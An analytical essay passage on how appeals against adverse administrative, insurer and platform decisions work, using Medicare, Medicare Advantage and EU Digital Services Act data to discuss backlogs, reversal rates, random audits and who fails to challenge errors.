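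A priority lane adds no reviewers, so it makes everyone else wait longer. In the office with 2,400 challenges waiting, suppose 100 of the 1,000 new ones each month go first. That leaves 700 decisions a month for the others, and the newest ordinary challenger waits about 3.4 months instead of three. If 600 a month claim priority, only 200 decisions remain, and the wait becomes a year. The lane therefore has to stay small, and people who don't know how to ask for priority lose most.

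### Deciding similar cases together

Renting oxygen equipment generates a new Medicare claim every month. If Medicare denied twelve claims for the same reason, the supplier had to appeal each one, and winning the first generally did not settle the rest. GAO criticised this in 2016. The following year, CMS told its contractors to consider earlier rulings in the same series and to look for similar pending appeals.

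Grouping claims favours suppliers with many identical ones. It can also help people who never objected, if the agency applies a ruling against a coded rule to everyone the rule affected. But a ruling against the group could also defeat the claim of someone whose facts differ, so people should be able to leave the group and have their own case heard.

Settlements resolve appeals faster than judges do, but they favour different appellants. In one Medicare programme, mediators had settled 4,245 appeals for 16 appellants by May 2016, more than four judges and their staff could decide in a year. A hospital that urgently needs cash has a reason to accept part of what it is owed, and a hospital with weak claims benefits from any payment. Individuals with one appeal each have little bargaining power.

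### Software and more reviewers

Software that can only grant challenges could also clear the backlog of 2,400. If it grants 300 of the 1,000 new challenges each month, reviewers can decide 100 more than they receive, and the backlog disappears in two years. People whose decisions contain easily verified mistakes benefit most, but those with complicated cases also wait less because the queue is shorter.

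When a program judges text, people have a reason to write whatever it approves. With a chatbot, a company can easily test a thousand wordings and submit the best one for every client. The program should therefore grant a challenge only if independent records, such as an employer's tax number, support it, no matter how persuasive the letter is.

Hiring more reviewers helps everyone with a good case and deters nobody except people filing for the delay. Naito's objection is that hiring can't keep up if the work keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year. If an office is just keeping up, multiplying its capacity by κ while the work grows at an annual rate g buys this many years:

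**ln κ / ln(1 + g)**

If the caseload grows 30% a year, doubling the staff keeps up with it for 2.6 years. At the European Ombudsman's 54%, it does so for 1.6 years. Naito is writing about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit any number of documents. For an agency, the number of adverse decisions it makes limits how many people can challenge them. Challenges may still grow a lot within that limit, because providers and patients appealed only 3% of the 123 million claims that Medicare refused in 2015.

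An agency can also reduce challenges by making fewer bad decisions. The hospitals asked the court to impose financial penalties on recovery auditors if judges often reversed their refusals. Boasberg left the choice of methods to HHS. Such penalties would deter careless refusals rather than appeals, although auditors might also drop cases that were right but hard to prove.

### Winning when the reviewer is late

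The hospitals also proposed that, from January 2021, anyone who had waited more than a year for a hearing should automatically win. HHS replied that providers would then file worthless appeals and wait to be paid. Boasberg shared some of this concern. He let the hospitals ask for such judgments if HHS missed its deadlines, but would not grant them automatically.

HHS was right about the incentive. If an office receives 1,000 challenges a month and decides 800, the other 200 would eventually win by default, without a review. If a company adds 1,000 worthless challenges a month, 1,200 would win by default, about 600 of them the company's. The rule puts the most pressure on the agency, but those who can file in bulk gain the most from it. Reviewers might also rush to refuse difficult cases before the deadline.

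Medicare already had a gentler rule, which let an appellant who had waited more than 90 days for a judge take the case to the next level, the Medicare Appeals Council. But the Council had 14,874 appeals waiting in 2015 and could decide only about 2,300 a year, so appellants who did this usually had to wait again.

If the agency is late, it is reasonable for an individual with one small dispute to win automatically, because the agency loses little if she was wrong and she can't overload the office alone. For larger sums, she should get only provisional payments while the agency is late. Companies that file in bulk should get interest instead, at a rate that makes delay expensive for the agency without rewarding bad claims.

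## Measuring whether the safeguard works

Most agencies can easily calculate what share of their adverse decisions people challenge (the take-up rate) and what share of those challenges succeed (the reversal rate). The people who challenge are not a random sample of everyone affected, so a low take-up rate does not prove that an agency's decisions are good, and a high reversal rate does not prove that they are bad.

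Suppose two agencies each make 10,000 adverse decisions. At both, 800 people object and 480 win, so take-up is 8% and the reversal rate is 60%. But 1% of the unchallenged decisions are wrong at the first agency, and 30% at the second. The first has made 572 mistakes and the second 3,240, although both publish the same take-up and reversal rates.

### The reversal rates in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

The Supreme Court faced this problem in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), when it considered how often the government wrongly stopped disability benefits. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among people who appealed after losing at reconsideration, the first stage of review. The government cited an overall reversal rate of 3.3%.

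Both figures can be true. Out of every 1,000 people refused benefits, 122 got the decision reversed. Powell noted that about three-quarters of these reversals came at reconsideration, which typically took two months. Excluding those, because those people went without money for a shorter time, leaves 33 reversals per 1,000 refusals, or 3.3%. If the 58.6% describes the same group, only about 56 of the 1,000 appealed further.

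Powell treated 12.2% as the overall error rate. That is correct only if the agency was right about everyone who gave up or never appealed, and he cited no evidence that it was. The 58.6% is no better as an error rate, since people who persist after losing once probably have stronger cases than those who stop.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the first official made a mistake. Claimants could add evidence at any stage, and in 30% to 40% of the appealed cases in fiscal year 1973 they had a new medical examination. Powell concluded that reversal rates were relevant but not decisive. He was right to distrust them, but the government could have measured its error rate better by rechecking a random sample of its decisions.

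### Refused care in Medicare Advantage

More than half of the people on Medicare get their coverage through private insurers, in a programme called Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require doctors to get approval before providing expensive care. In 2024, they refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

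Multiplying the two rates shows that about 9% of all refusals ended in a reversal. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the true error rate was at least 9%. It could have been far higher, because nobody appealed 88.5% of the refusals.

The rates vary widely with the type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises findings by Medicare's inspectors on patients who needed further care after a hospital stay:

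| Care refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The 95% overturn rate looks damning, and HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) concludes that insurers initially refused some patients necessary care. KFF suggests another possible reason for the high rate. If an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the insurer's quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore refuse many requests and approve those that are appealed. That would also be bad for patients, but it would need a different remedy, because training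 staff to read files more carefully doesn't prevent deliberate refusals.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) provides the newest figures. In 2025, six large Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. These figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted them by enrolment, so they do not show that the reversal rate fell from 80.7%. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share of refusals people appealed.

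### Platform decisions in the European Union

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The announcement doesn't give the total number of moderation decisions, so the share that users challenged can't be calculated from it either.

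Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, one of the certified outside bodies that also hear these disputes, received 43,000 of them between October 2025 and September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* gives the outcomes of the roughly 16,800 it decided:

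| Outcome | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision | 3,700 |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the decision | 1,300 |
| Ruled for the user because the platform did not send the content | 10,000 |
| Ruled for the platform because the law did not cover the dispute | 1,950 |

The centre overturned 74% of the decisions it could review. It ruled for the user in just over 80% of all its decisions, but it examined the content and found a mistake in only about 22%. Journalists, platforms and regulators could accurately quote different figures because each one measures something different.

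Most of the 10,000 default rulings concerned suspended accounts, and they show that platforms withheld the evidence, not that the suspensions were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) reports that the centre could review fewer than 150 suspensions. The centre overturned 35% of these, compared with 59% of all the decisions it reviewed in that period. The platforms chose which files to send, so the 35% may not be typical of suspensions overall.

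The rise from 59% to 74% doesn't prove that moderation got worse, because a different mix of disputes can change the average even if the platforms make the same mistakes as before. Scams became the most common subject of eligible disputes in the later period, and the centre found that about 86% of the reported scam posts it reviewed broke the platforms' rules.

In the EU's out-of-court dispute system, platforms pay the dispute bodies' fees whether they win or lose, and users currently pay nothing. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) argues that this rewards bodies for handling many disputes rather than for handling them well. To test for bias, a second body could decide a random sample of the same disputes without seeing the first rulings.

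Winning a dispute also doesn't guarantee a remedy. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues), an article partly written by User Rights staff, reports that TikTok ultimately handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%.

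### Auditing the decisions nobody challenged

An agency can estimate its real error rate by checking a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged. Suppose it makes 10,000 adverse decisions, people challenge 800, and reviewers reverse 480. Auditors then pick 400 of the other 9,200 at random and find that 32, or 8%, are wrong.

If 8% of all the unchallenged decisions are wrong, the agency has made about 736 mistakes that it didn't know about. A different sample of 400 would have given a slightly different answer. The usual 95% margin of error is:

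**1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 400) ≈ 2.7 percentage points**

The plausible range is therefore 5.3% to 10.7% of the 9,200 decisions, or roughly 490 to 980 unseen errors.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 480 / 800 | 60% |
| Reversals as a share of all decisions | 480 / 10,000 | 4.8% |
| Overall error rate | (480 + 736) / 10,000 | About 12% |
| Share of errors caught by challenge | 480 / (480 + 736) | About 39% |

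The overall error rate is one-fifth of the reversal rate, but 2.5 times the rate the agency would calculate if it assumed that everyone who didn't challenge a decision had no complaint. Allowing for the margin of error, challenges catch between 33% and 49% of the mistakes.

These estimates assume that the reviewers were right about all 800 challenges. Auditors should check some of those decisions too. If they found that a tenth of the 320 unsuccessful challengers should have won, that would add 32 errors. Like reviewers, auditors need evidence from outside the file, such as a payslip or a phone call to the person affected.

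The audit supplies the share of decisions that are wrong (12%) and the share of those errors that are caught (39%), the two quantities in the earlier net-benefit formula that were hardest to estimate. Without it, the agency would not know that most of its errors go uncaught. With the other figures from the ten-day example, and all 480 reversals coming before the decisions take effect, the wait loses about $16 per decision. If clearer letters raised the share of errors caught to 60%, and the reversal rate stayed the same, the wait would gain about $22 per decision.

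A sample large enough for the whole programme may be too small for the groups most at risk. If 5% of the people affected need a translator, a sample of 400 will include about 20 of them. Four errors among those 20 would suggest an error rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The agency should sample these groups separately and more heavily.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, reports an audit of 250 randomly sampled refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Experts reviewed the files, and doctors read the medical records in some of them. The inspectors estimated that 13% of the refusals were for care that met Medicare's rules. In an earlier study, they had found that insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals that people appealed.

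In 2018, insurers refused 1.5 million requests and reversed 86,193 of those refusals after an appeal, or just under 6%. If 13% of refusals were wrong that year, as in the audit, then about 195,000 were wrong and appeals corrected at most 44% of them. The comparison is rough because the audit covered a different year and only the largest insurers.

### Who stays silent

In a classic 1980 article, the legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat write that for a dispute to begin, a person has to notice that something has harmed her, blame somebody for it, and then ask for a remedy. Automated decisions can stop people at the first step, as happened to the mother whose son lost Medicaid over an unreturned form.

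Others notice the problem but don't know they can object. In 2024 the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, published a survey of insured Americans. Fewer than half of those who thought a medical bill was wrong had challenged it. Those who hadn't most often said they didn't know they had the right, and this was especially common among younger people and those with low incomes.

Homeowners can appeal the official valuation used to set their property tax, and these appeals offer some of the clearest evidence of unequal take-up. *The Assessment Gap* (2022), by the economists Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard, examined appeals in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Black and Hispanic homeowners were less likely to appeal than others, less likely to win if they did, and received smaller reductions when they won. Across the United States, valuations of these groups' homes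 were already too high, on average, relative to sale prices, so appeals probably widened the gap.

The institution also influences who objects. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 19.9% of refusals by the insurer CVS Health but only 1.6% of those by Kaiser, according to KFF. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may be reluctant to challenge its refusals. A low appeal rate can also have a harmless explanation. In traditional Medicare, a supplier whose request for equipment fails can often correct the paperwork and resubmit it, which doesn't count as an appeal.

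The European Commission's preliminary findings were that people who appealed decisions on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they thought the decision was wrong or attach evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that, under commitments that became binding on 30 November 2026, Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. These changes may raise both the take-up rate and the reversal rate, even if Meta's first decisions are no worse than before. The Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* examines another problem area, how platforms tell users about outside dispute bodies.

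Some obstacles to appealing may mostly deter people with weak cases. *AppealMod* (Atreja et al., 2024) describes a four-month randomised experiment in a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. Some banned users had to answer extra questions before a moderator would see their appeal. Most gave up, and moderators saw only 30% of their appeals. But moderators granted about as many appeals as in the comparison group, which had no extra questions.

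This helps overworked reviewers, but it doesn't show that the same kinds of people got through. Answering questions about a Reddit ban is also easier than finding a five-year-old payslip while short of money. An agency that adds a step to its process should examine who drops out as well as how many.

### Do appeal rights make decisions seem fairer?

People may value the right to challenge a decision even if they never use it. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) draws on psychological research to argue that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they receive reasons they can understand and a credible chance of having the decision reviewed. Experiments with automated decisions only partly support this.

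In a large online experiment on social media moderation published in 2020, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios compared several kinds of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals led people to rate the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, rate the system as more accountable, or feel more in control. Many participants used their appeals to object to the platform's rules, to automation itself or to inconsistent enforcement, which reviewing a single post again could not resolve.

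In a 2023 experiment, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a chance to contest it. People who could contest the decision rated the procedure as fairer, and people who received an explanation rated the information as fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

People also care what kind of review they get. Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022) had participants choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They rated as fairest a human review they could take part in, partly because they expected it to give them the best chance of winning.

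In a 2024 survey experiment with 847 people, Saja Aljuneidi and colleagues tested explanations for AI decisions in public administration. More detailed explanations made the decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again. In their comments, participants suggested that more human involvement and a way to appeal would help.

Vaccaro's and Yurrita's results may differ because one study concerned social media and the other a loan, or because they measured fairness differently. Yurrita's participants judged a scenario and had no real loan at stake. Someone who has waited four months for a reviewer's answer may feel differently about the procedure from someone who has only read that an appeal is available.

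Perceived fairness is a poor measure of whether the safeguard works, because an agency could make its decisions seem fairer by advertising an appeal that almost never succeeds. It is still worth measuring, since people who distrust a process may not use it.

### Can individual challenges fix a systematic error?

Critics of individual rights to challenge decisions argue that challenges correct single errors without fixing the system that causes them. In the audit example, reviewers correct 480 decisions while the software keeps making the same mistakes. Appeals may even help keep a bad rule in place, because the people best able to fight it win their own cases and then stop contesting it, as happened with Robodebt.

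The main reply is that challenges reveal errors that nobody inside the agency was looking for. In 2022 the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. By the commission's account, a rejected applicant had applied again with a later date of birth and been offered an interview. The commission then identified more than 200 other rejected applicants, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. One applicant's suspicion started the case, but Stewart attributes the result to the commission's ability to compare outcomes across applicants.

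Whether challenges or audits find an error first depends on whether the people affected can see it. Suppose a coding mistake affects 1% of the 10,000 decisions. If people notice it and challenge it at the usual 8% rate, the agency will receive about eight challenges with the same cause, and a clerk who records the reasons for each reversal could spot the pattern within weeks. If they can't see the mistake, it may produce no challenges. A random audit of 400 files would still include about four affected files on average, with only about a 2% chance of including none.

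The inspectors' audit of Medicare Advantage found that some insurers were refusing requests based on medical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before approving a more advanced scan. Most patients could not have identified this cause. A patient could have appealed and won without learning that the insurer applied the same criterion to everyone. But the inspectors published their findings in April 2022, almost three years after the June 2019 refusals. That was much too late for someone who had needed a scan, so patients still needed a way to challenge their own refusals.

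### Automatic review, similar cases and outside audits

Automatic review protects people who don't know how to object. Medicare Advantage already sends appeals that the insurer rejects to outside review automatically, though this doesn't help people who never file the first appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in 2025, compared with 47% for Medicaid's private insurers and 43% for insurers selling coverage under the Affordable Care Act, where review isn't automatic. Medicare's inspectors, cited by KFF, have suggested that insurers examine appeals more carefully when they expect outside review. The programmes cover different patients and services, so the expectation of review may explain only part of the gap.

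Reviewing every decision automatically would usually cost too much. At the $300 per review used in earlier examples, checking all 9,200 unchallenged decisions would cost $2.76 million, or $3,750 for each of the 736 errors. Preventing an error saves only $2,000 on average.

Knowing why the errors occurred can make finding the rest much cheaper. Suppose 20 of the 32 errors in the audit arose because the software counted one employer twice. About 460 of the 736 unseen errors would then have the same cause. If a search finds 2,000 files in which two employers have similar names, reviewing only those would cost $600,000, or about $1,300 per error. Whenever a successful challenge reveals a cause that other files could share, the agency should search for those files and correct any errors without waiting for people to object. Abiri likewise argues that remedies should fix the rules as well as the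 individual outcomes.

An outside auditor should choose the sample, since an agency that picks its own files can leave out the embarrassing ones. The auditor also needs records of individual decisions, because averages can conceal differences between groups. When the HHS Office of Inspector General examined individual requests for skilled nursing care under Medicare, it found that insurers had refused 40% of requests from nursing home residents and 11% of requests from everyone else. The office wants CMS to collect such records regularly, including the type of service and the name of any contractor that made the decision.

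### What to publish

Appeal approval rates and refusal rates should be reported with the counts behind them. KFF points out that an insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals may have rejected a thousand or received none. Refusal rates can also mislead. In 2024, UnitedHealth and Elevance both refused about 13 requests for every 100 members, but UnitedHealth's refusal rate was 12.8% and Elevance's was 4.2%, because Elevance received three times as many requests per member.

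An agency should publish the following figures for each type of decision, with separate results for groups that may have trouble objecting:

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Take-up rate | One group challenges much less often than others, although audits find as many errors in its cases |
| Reversal rate, with the number of challenges | A very high rate suggests careless first decisions, and a rate near zero suggests that reviewers are just confirming them |
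| Error rate in a random sample of unchallenged decisions | It rises while take-up stays the same, so people are not noticing the mistakes |
| Share of all errors caught by challenge | It falls after a change to the letter, the form or the deadline |
| Reasons for reversals | The same reason keeps appearing, so nobody has fixed the cause |
| Rulings made without the evidence | They become more common, so the decision-maker may be withholding files |
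| Time from the decision to the remedy | People typically wait longer than they can manage without the money or service |
| Share of reversals actually carried out | It is below 100% |
| Similar cases corrected after a reversal | There are none, even though the error came from a shared rule or data source |
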